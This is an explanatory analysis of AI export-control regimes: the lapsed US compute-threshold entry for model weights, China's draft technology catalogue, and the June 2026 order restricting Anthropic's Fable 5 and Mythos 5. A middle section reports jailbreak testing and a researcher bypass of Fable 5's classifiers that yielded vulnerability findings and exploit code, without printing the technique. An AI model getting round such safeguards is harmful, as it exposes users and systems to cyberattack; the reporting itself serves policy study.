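Two governments have tried to control AI models much as BIS controls chips, by setting a numerical threshold and requiring a licence for anything above it. The United States put the weights of the most advanced models on the Commerce Control List in January 2025, never enforced the entry, and removed it on 19 November 2026. China published a draft in October 2026 that uses the same threshold, 10^26 training operations, alongside two other tests. As of December 2026, exporters don't need a licence under either text, although China already requires them to register. Both texts are still specific enough to apply to a modified model.

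### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The US entry, ECCN 4E091, appeared in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the "parameters" (every value learned during training, mainly the weights) of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS left model architecture out of the entry. Architectures are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, and without trained weights they produce meaningless output.

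BIS chose to control weights because training a model of this size takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, but a thief can copy the finished file and send it anywhere at once. Someone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily. BIS therefore set a presumption of denial for most of the world, arguing that a terrorist group that obtained the file even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

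The entry did not restrict using a model over the internet. A company in Brazil could send questions to a controlled model on American servers without a licence and needed one only to receive the model's weights.

The count of "operations" was cumulative. It included any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating training data. If a developer used 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model and sent the weights to a customer abroad, the entry did not cover that export. If the customer then fine-tuned the model with another 6 × 10^24 operations, the total became 1.01 × 10^26 and the result fell under the entry. The customer would have noticed this only if the developer had disclosed its own figure.

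It is unclear how this definition applies to merged models. If someone averages the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, adding the figures gives 1.2 × 10^26. But if both are fine-tuned versions of one parent, that sum counts the parent's training twice.

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, arguing that performance rises with compute for a fixed architecture, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. But developers keep changing their architectures and training methods. In the same document, BIS attributed part of the lead of closed models to private algorithmic advances that get more capability from the same computation. If so, two models trained with the same number of operations can differ considerably in capability, and the entry would have treated them alike.

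The proxy did have a practical advantage over tests of a model's abilities, which can't be run until the model exists. Developers of the largest models set a compute budget before training starts, so they could tell in advance whether a model would need a licence.

Government experts expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS chose not to set a lower threshold because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers offered comparable ones.

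### Exceptions tied to open-weight models

The entry did not cover published weights, so a developer could free a model's weights from control by publishing them, as the author of encryption source code can with the code. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time. It judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks.

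Two notes extended this exception to some closed models. Both relied on a reference figure, R, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. Capability meant performance on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

- Note 2 released any closed model trained with fewer than R operations. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model weaker than one that is free to download.
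- Note 1 released a closed model that someone had made by training a published one further, if the additional training was no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of R, whichever was higher.

The percentage becomes the higher limit once R exceeds 8 × 10^25. Suppose the best open model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations and R equals that number. A company downloads the model, adds 3.5 × 10^25 operations and keeps the result private. The total of 1.95 × 10^26 is above both 10^26 and R, but the addition is below the allowance of 4 × 10^25, so the company needs no licence to export the weights. It would have needed one if it had added 4.5 × 10^25.

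R has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on whose training methods one assumes. If open-model developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation, R can fall while their models improve. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs of released Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations as of October 2026. If one of those models were the best open model and R were about 2 × 10^25, Note 2 would not release any model above the 10^26 threshold from control. An American developer would then need a licence to export a closed model weaker than a Chinese one that anyone could download, which is the result BIS wanted to avoid. If R were estimated using older, less efficient methods, it would be higher and the American model might not need a licence.

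BIS left such questions to guidance on its website and to technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. An exporter could rely on either to classify its own model, or ask BIS for a ruling.

### The three country tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three licensing tiers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The tiers applied to chips as well as model weights.

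| Tier | Members | Controlled weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Licence exception, or presumption of approval | Generally no licence after certification |
| Middle | All remaining countries, such as Brazil, India and Poland | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval up to a national quota |
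| Embargoed | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The national quota totalled 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. A government that gave the United States satisfactory security assurances could have its quota doubled. Data-centre operators that passed a separate vetting process had their own allowance in each country, which rose to about 320,000 H100s by 2027. BIS intended these limits to keep vetted operators in the middle tier about a year behind the largest training clusters.

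For weights, the location of a company's headquarters mattered as well as the location of the office receiving them. A German company that met security conditions could use the licence exception to receive controlled weights at its office in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not use the exception even at an office in Germany.

### Weights trained or modified abroad

BIS also extended the entry to foreign developers through a foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that usually applies US law to physical products made abroad with American technology. For model weights, BIS treated a data centre as a "plant" and its chips and servers as "major components" of that plant. If those components were subject to the EAR and fell under the entries for advanced computing equipment, any weights they produced that met the 4E091 test were also subject to the EAR. BIS argued that nobody could train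 a model at this scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology.

Under a note to the rule, foreign-produced weights stayed in the entry after someone trained them further or changed them by fine-tuning, quantisation or "other techniques". BIS explained that doing this work on uncontrolled hardware would not take the weights outside US law.

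Suppose a French developer trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on H100s in Norway, then fine-tuned it on older chips that no advanced-computing entry covers. The weights would still be subject to the EAR. To sell them to a Brazilian company, the developer would need a US licence, which BIS would presumptively refuse. The see-through rule for munitions similarly disregards the value and proportion of the American contribution, but it applies to products that contain American parts, whereas these weights contain none and were only calculated with the help of American-designed chips.

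BIS was also concerned about cloud companies in the United States that train models for customers. If the customer was the American subsidiary of a company from outside the allied tier, the cloud company had to treat the job as a red flag, because the subsidiary could easily send the finished weights to its parent. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

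### Three derivatives under the US entry

The following cases assume that none of the models is published and that R is below 10^26, so Note 2 releases none of them.

| Derivative | Operations that count | Under 4E091? | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy of a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | The parent's training compute |
| Closed model of 8 × 10^25 operations, given 3 × 10^25 more | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | The cumulative total |
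| Small model trained with 10^24 operations on answers from the 1.2 × 10^26 model | 10^24 | Probably not | The small model's own training compute |

Quantising the weights rounds them but doesn't undo any of the training that produced them. The note on foreign-produced weights mentions quantisation, and reading the same entry differently for a copy made in the United States would be odd. Controlling the copy makes sense, since more buyers can run it than can run the original. But the entry would also cover a copy rounded so coarsely that it hardly works, because rounding doesn't change the number of operations used to train the model.

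The additional training of 3 × 10^25 operations puts the model 10^25 over the threshold. Its developer could have avoided the entry by adding slightly less than 2 × 10^25. Note 1 doesn't exempt the model because the parent is closed. If the parent had been the best open model, with R at 8 × 10^25, the allowance would have been 2 × 10^25 and the entry would still have covered the result. Operations count the same whatever the subject of the additional training, whether French poetry or chemistry.

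The distilled model is not controlled because its weights are trained from scratch with only 1% of the threshold amount of computation. Generating the large model's answers appears to count as collecting training data, which the definition excludes. BIS might have argued that distillation was one of the "other techniques" in the note on foreign-produced weights. That reading is strained, since the note concerns a model that someone has modified, and distillation creates a new small model without changing the large one.

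The answer would probably change if the developer made the small model by cutting layers out of the large one before training it on the large one's answers. The remaining weights would come from the original run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the cumulative count would include that run. Two models of the same size and ability could get opposite classifications if only one started from the large model's weights. A licensor would need the training records to tell them apart.

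### Why the United States dropped the entry

Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS also cited diplomatic tension with trading partners that the rule had put in a second tier.

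Chip companies had argued that countries facing quotas would buy from China instead. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on American AI. The European Commission welcomed the rescission, as several EU member states had been in the middle tier. These complaints were about chips and the ranking of countries, so they are little help in judging whether 10^26 operations was a sensible test for weights.

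The announcement did not change the regulations, and the entry remained in them for another 18 months while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined to enforce it. According to Holland & Knight, the rule of 19 November 2026 then removed ECCN 4E091, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the associated licence exception. In its summary, BIS described this as formalising the earlier decision. The new controls apply to chips and remote computing power and set no compute threshold for weights.

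The government can still restrict a model through end-use controls or through a letter to a single company, such as the one it sent the developer Anthropic in June 2026.

### China's Announcement 48

In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Fourteen of the additions would be prohibited (code J) and 26 would be restricted (code X), which means exporting them would require a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the catalogue is based on China's foreign-trade law and is separate from its dual-use regime, although the AI entries address similar risks.

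The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six prohibited AI technologies and 17 restricted ones. The prohibited group includes certain tools for generating malicious code, and high-performance agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks) for defence, core government systems and other sensitive settings. It also includes large models that a company trains on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal class of data, and then offers as a service.

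For the most capable general models, the draft would require a licence to export the core technology if any one of three conditions holds:

- Training took 10^26 or more floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model's capability is at a "global leading" level, meaning a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

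The core technology in the Chinese draft includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for speeding up training and use. This is much broader than the US entry, which covered only the weights. A Chinese company could need a licence to share a training method abroad even if the model stayed in China.

A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", a class below core data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a large model as restricted if it used such data and met one of the size or ranking tests. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the data entry as independent of the others, which fits the draft better because the entry has its own exemptions. A model is exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data, the data did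 not substantially improve core research capability in the field, the developer took security measures, and the output does not reproduce the data. It is also exempt if the important data was lawfully public. Neither exemption affects the three conditions on capability and size.

The data entries classify by origin, and the model's origin here is its training data. A company that trains a model on restricted data in China still has to consider the entry, even if it sends only the weights abroad.

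According to The Straits Times, the Commerce Ministry said it wanted to stop non-state actors from using AI against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. ChinaTalk argues that the rules on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, while those on cyber tools and training data mainly protect state security. The core-technology entry supports this because it is broad enough to cover a company's training methods, which are very useful to a competitor but of little use to an attacker.

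The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. It was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

### Registration and published weights

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters of any of the 40 technologies must register before exporting. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. It applies to a transfer of ownership to a foreign party, a licence to use the technology abroad (including a licence of model weights), a change that puts the technology's owner or controller abroad, and anything else the ministry specifies.

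ChinaTalk links the trigger on control to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new system, the government could use export controls to handle a similar sale.

Registration gives the ministry information about what companies are exporting before it decides what to restrict. It isn't a licence, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn against confusing the two. Akin considers the scope of the duty to register unsettled. For instance, the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

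How a company supplies a model would matter as much as what the model is. Suppose a Chinese developer has an unpublished model with three trillion parameters, and the draft takes effect as written:

- Foreign customers who use it through a website, an app or a programming interface receive a service, which would remain outside the controls, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.
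- Installing the model on servers abroad would be an export. If the developer owns the servers, it could qualify for automatic licensing.
- Handing the weights to a bank in Singapore would need an ordinary licence.
- Publishing the weights could qualify for automatic licensing. Once they were public, later exports of the same weights would fall outside the catalogue.

Under ECCN 4E091, a developer could publish without asking for permission, whereas the Chinese draft exempts only technology that is already public and offers open-source exporters an easier licensing procedure. Even an automatic licence would presumably give the ministry a record of the release and a chance to change its policy. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the draft becomes final. Shivam notes that businesses in India and elsewhere depend on these releases and don't know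 whether future ones will need approval.

### Derivatives under the Chinese draft

The lists of core technologies in ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal have no separate item for fine-tuned, quantised or distilled models, so the classification of such a model would depend on how officials apply the three conditions to it.

A quantised copy has as many parameters as its parent, so it would stay above two trillion if the parent was. If the parent was over the limit only because of its training compute, the copy is over the limit only if that compute counts towards it. It probably should, since the copy contains the results of the same training. Whether earlier compute counts also matters for the closed model that goes from 8 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The draft covers that model if compute is counted cumulatively. If only the latest training run counts, the model has to meet one of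 the other two conditions to be covered.

The small distilled model would be far below the compute and parameter limits, but the ranking condition could still cover it. ChinaTalk lists the possible measures as overall performance, specialised ability, global usage, safety, training efficiency "or others". A cheap model that performs unusually well for its size could reach the top ten for efficiency, and a popular one could reach it for usage. The Chinese draft could therefore control distilled models in a way the American text could not, although many of the models it covered would not be dangerous.

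Fine-tuning creates the opposite problem. Someone might briefly train a model just outside the top ten until it led the world on a specialised test, such as finding software flaws. The model would then need a licence, even though its size had not changed and its training compute had barely risen. That is the right result for a licensor worried about dangerous abilities, but it depends on someone running the test.

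### How easily developers could avoid each threshold

A licensing authority cannot tell from a model's weights how many operations were used to train it, so it needs records from the developer or the data centre to check a compute threshold. A developer can also stay below 10^26 operations without falsifying its records, by improving its training methods, stopping training early or distilling a larger model.

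The parameter count is the easiest to verify, because anyone with the file can count the numbers in it, but it is also the easiest to design around. A developer could shrink a planned model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.95 trillion and probably lose little ability, much as Nvidia trimmed the H20 to 32 points below the TPP limit. Averaging the weights of two models with 1.5 trillion parameters each produces a third of the same size. Fine-tuning usually leaves the count unchanged too, so a harmless parent and its dangerous derivative would usually fall on the same side of the threshold.

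China has a good reason to use it anyway. Many large Chinese models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token (a word or piece of a word). A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

One of the four Chinese models that ChinaTalk places above two trillion parameters is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active at a time. By this formula, it would reach 10^26 operations only after about 175 trillion tokens, while a model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would reach that level after about 7 trillion. The parameter test therefore covers models that the compute test misses, and it will cover more of them as developers build larger ones. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

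A developer would find it harder to avoid the top-ten condition deliberately, because it attracts customers by doing well in public comparisons. It could keep a model off leaderboards, but outsiders can test any model they can use. But the condition is much harder to apply, because the draft names no ranking body, existing rankings often disagree, and a model that nobody outside the company has used has no public ranking when the company has to decide whether it needs a licence. A model's rank also depends on how rivals will perform next month, which the exporter can't calculate in advance as it can its own compute and parameters.

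Rankings also measure how a model compares with others, not the harm it could do. As better models appear, an older one drops out of the top ten and may lose its licence requirement even though its abilities have not changed. That is reasonable if equivalent models are freely available by then, which was BIS's argument for Note 2. The argument is weaker if the top ten models are all closed, because a buyer could then get the eleventh-ranked model's weights without a licence and could not get anything as capable elsewhere.

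The Chinese draft requires a licence if a model meets any one of the three conditions, so a developer who wants to avoid a licence has to stay below all three. The trimmed model with 1.95 trillion parameters would still need a licence if it ranked ninth in the world. The drawback is that the widest condition determines how many exporters need licences, and a translation model could need one because it was among the ten most used.

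## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models from the American developer Anthropic. It restricted them by name, without using a compute threshold or an entry on the control list. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. The restriction lasted 18 days, and the government has never fully explained it.

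### How the two models are related

In its system card, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one new model. Fable 5 is for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and the model's responses. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

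Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted. At first Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Anthropic also planned to let selected biology researchers use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the older model, and that performance in those sessions was effectively the same as Mythos 5's. Someone who uses Fable 5 to plan a budget is therefore using the full model, and notices a difference only in areas that would worry a licensor.

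Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic wrote that preventing such techniques completely was "likely impossible", and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

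### Eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic released both versions on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever located. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary.

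This was an is-informed letter, like the one that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. Such letters suit emergencies because they take effect immediately and without public consultation. But other developers cannot learn where the limit is from a confidential letter, and the public saw the wording of this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching off both models for every customer. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to evaluate whether they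 needed internal controls on users' nationality.

Most of what is known about the government's concern comes from Anthropic. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement on 12 June had mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

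Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and gave users nothing new. It reported that, on the same tasks, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. These results are good evidence that the reported answers were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the safeguards, because a technique that produced an ordinary answer in one test might produce a more dangerous one in another. Anthropic said the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own assessment.

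The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which, according to GovConWire, operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time.

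Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic announced four commitments alongside the lifting:

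- It will give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard.

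Anthropic presented these commitments as a mix of existing practices and new proposals. Its announcement does not say that the controls would return if Anthropic broke one, but BIS could reimpose them by sending another letter.

### Whether safeguards justify a lower tier

A licensor that puts Mythos 5 in a high tier has to decide whether Fable 5 can go in a lower one, based on what the user receives.

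Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. The classifiers are separate systems, so a recipient who runs the weights on their own machines can leave them out. For an export of weights, Fable 5 therefore belongs in the same tier as Mythos 5. It would also fail the test for releasing a weakened organism from controls, because its underlying ability is intact.

A customer who only sends questions to Anthropic's servers can't remove the classifiers, and Anthropic can replace them after a failure, as it did in June. Anthropic also keeps all traffic with both models for 30 days, so it can look for misuse that the classifiers missed. A lower tier is reasonable for this kind of access if the safeguards work well enough, but that standard is hard to define.

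Under a simple rule that any successful bypass returns the safeguarded version to its parent's tier, no version would keep its lower tier for long, because according to Anthropic every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses. The company warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. The warning is probably right for models as capable as Mythos 5, but it is too broad as a general claim, because a model with no dangerous ability does not need safeguards to stay in a low tier.

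A classifier's success rate alone would not show how well it prevents harm. If a classifier stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). That would matter a great deal if one answer were enough to cause serious harm, but less if the answer were available elsewhere or the developer noticed the failed attempts and closed the account. Anthropic says that in the small share of cases its new classifier misses, the answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

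Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available;
- how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks;
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first two criteria. The first criterion resembles the reasoning behind Note 2 of the old US entry on model weights, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. A licensor could use such scores to set the threshold at which a version loses its lower tier, as long as someone other than the developer did the scoring. The 30 June proposal was a way to decide how urgently a developer should respond, and it did not set a threshold of this kind.

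In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members asked the government to state its standard. They asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one model, whether unrestricted models had it too, and whether the department had tested them all the same way. They also asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and what criteria would end the restriction. They requested answers by 26 June, the day of the partial release.

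If a small model that anyone can use produces the same result, restricting Fable 5 does little to keep that result from attackers. If officials instead feared that the bypass would reach further, a short suspension while they checked was a form of classification by presumption, and the harm it caused has to be weighed against the harm they expected from the bypass. Without published criteria, other developers cannot tell which of these reasons led to the order.

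### Whether a model's answer is an export

The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on section 744.22 of the EAR, an end-use control on military intelligence. That section concerns users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce could argue that an intelligence officer can hide behind an account in Norway, so only a worldwide requirement would work. But the letter did not include that argument or identify any military-intelligence use for the models.

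Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they said the statute requires before the department identifies such a technology.

Even with a valid basis for controlling the models, Commerce can require a licence only for something that counts as an export. Sending an item abroad is one. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is another, called a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. Someone who types a question to Fable 5 never receives its weights or source code. The legal position therefore varies with what Anthropic provides:

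| What Anthropic does | Is it an export or a deemed export? |
|---|---|
| Copies the weights to a server in another country | Yes, if the weights are a controlled item |
| Lets a foreign engineer in its US office work with the weights | Probably, as a release of technology |
| Answers a question from a foreign national in the United States | Disputed |
| Answers a question from someone abroad | Disputed |

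BIS's earlier positions favour the view that answering a question does not release the model. In a 2016 rule, it said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Harvard Law Review concludes that if answering a question is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals who use the models inside the United States.

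Commerce's best reply would probably be that access to the model slowly transfers the technology through distillation. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation attempts by foreign developers and built a classifier against them. Harvard Law Review counters that skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving that program to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. The distillation argument also has a practical weakness. Distillation requires many queries, so the argument supports limiting suspicious volumes of traffic much better than it supports a ban on answering a Canadian lawyer.

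The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, which Harvard Law Review also discusses. An individual answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. The user receives the answer, so the release would not be in doubt. But the June letter named the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make.

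Other legal authorities fit no better. The unenforced ECCN 4E091 had never restricted the use of a model over the internet. The Treasury's sanctions powers can cover cloud services, as its Russia sanctions do, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials". The EAR has a related exception for widely disseminated software, which Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly use. The exception would help Anthropic more with Fable 5 than with Mythos 5, which only a small group could use.

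The November 2026 rule on rented chips largely avoided this problem because its main control applies to shipping the chips. If a model stays on American servers, BIS has no shipment to license, so a similar rule for models would need either a broader reading of "release" or a new law.

### Legion's lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a US customer that makes software for litigation lawyers, sued the government over the export curbs in the federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and the company said it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its work. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

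Legion LegalTech asked the court to set the order aside, according to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials.

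The court does not appear to have published a ruling, and it is unclear whether the case is still active. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so it could argue that nothing remains for a judge to decide. Legion could reply that BIS may send another letter at any time, and that an order lasting less than three weeks will usually end before a court can rule on it. Unless a court accepts that reply in this case or a later one, whether a model's answer is an export may remain unresolved.

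### Whether the order would reach a successor

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of a new model, with "identical model weights". The June order had ended by then, but suppose it had still been in force.

The licence requirement applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Elsewhere the letter referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could mean the whole family but is more likely shorthand for the two named models. On that narrower reading, Anthropic could have offered the newer Fable 5.1 to foreign users without a licence, even though Anthropic says it matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on the company's cybersecurity tests.

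It would also have continued to cover Fable 5 after Anthropic installed the new classifier, because the name had not changed. An order based on names therefore doesn't account for improvements in capability or safeguards. A new name for an unchanged model should make no difference, but the quoted wording doesn't specify how much Anthropic would have to change before the model counted as a different one.

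BIS can write a broader letter, as it did in its H20 notice, which also covered equivalent Nvidia chips. A letter about an AI model could cover any model from the same developer that reached a stated score on a cybersecurity test. The developer would have to run the test on each new version, and BIS would have to choose a test that measured the danger it was concerned about.

Fable 5.1 also shows how quickly the boundary between two sets of safeguards can move. It lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers had blocked as ambiguous. Anthropic widened the safety margin elsewhere, so the classifiers still block some harmless requests. A licensor that approved "Fable with its safeguards" in July would need to know whether the approval covered the safeguards in place in September.

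### Regulating access and use in place of models

One response to these difficulties is to stop assigning tiers to models and regulate who can use them, and for what. Anthropic already does much of this. By September it was offering the same weights in three ways:

| Product | Who can use it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | The general public | Most tasks, with high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity blocked |
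| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations | More in the areas for which Anthropic has vetted them |
| Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 | All customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Scan code for vulnerabilities and get suggested repairs |

A rule about access can distinguish between these products, which carry different risks, but a classification of the weights cannot. An access rule can also be more precise than an export tier, since it can allow a vetted biologist to get help with biology but not with hacking. If the conditions attach to the customer, they can carry over to the next version of the model without a new classification.

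The June order restricted access by nationality, which was a poor guide to danger. It shut out Anthropic's foreign engineers and Legion's Canadian developers, while an American criminal would have needed no licence. Anthropic also could not check nationality fast enough to apply the rule, so everyone lost access. A requirement to identify customers before giving them the less restricted version would be easier to follow, because that version has fewer customers and Anthropic already vets them.

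Rules about use have a different weakness, which is that they may apply too late. Existing end-use controls apply when an exporter knows about a prohibited use, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users rarely knows what each of them intends. Criminal law usually applies after an attack. Monitoring can partly solve this problem, but it somewhat reduces customers' privacy.

Regulating access also works only while the developer keeps the weights. Distillation can weaken control more gradually, because whoever trains the new model controls it. Models still need testing, since someone has to decide that Mythos 5.1 should be limited to vetted users and Opus 4.8 should not. Regulating access does make mistakes easier to correct, because a developer can tighten access to a model on its own servers within hours.

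### Executive Order 14409 and new versions

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump chose a voluntary approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), his executive order of 2 June, directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

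The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Lutnick's letter did not formally contradict that, because it relied on export law. But a developer could conclude that a model released without government clearance might be withdrawn a few days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, even without an export order. Cooperation is still formally voluntary, but developers now have a strong reason to cooperate.

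The agencies had until 1 August to set up the measuring process and the framework. The Congressional Research Service's note *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (9 July 2026) pointed out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It warned of gaps if large developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Neither the order nor the note names a qualifying model. Because the test concerns cyber capability, the order gives no reason to expect it to cover a model dangerous only in biology.

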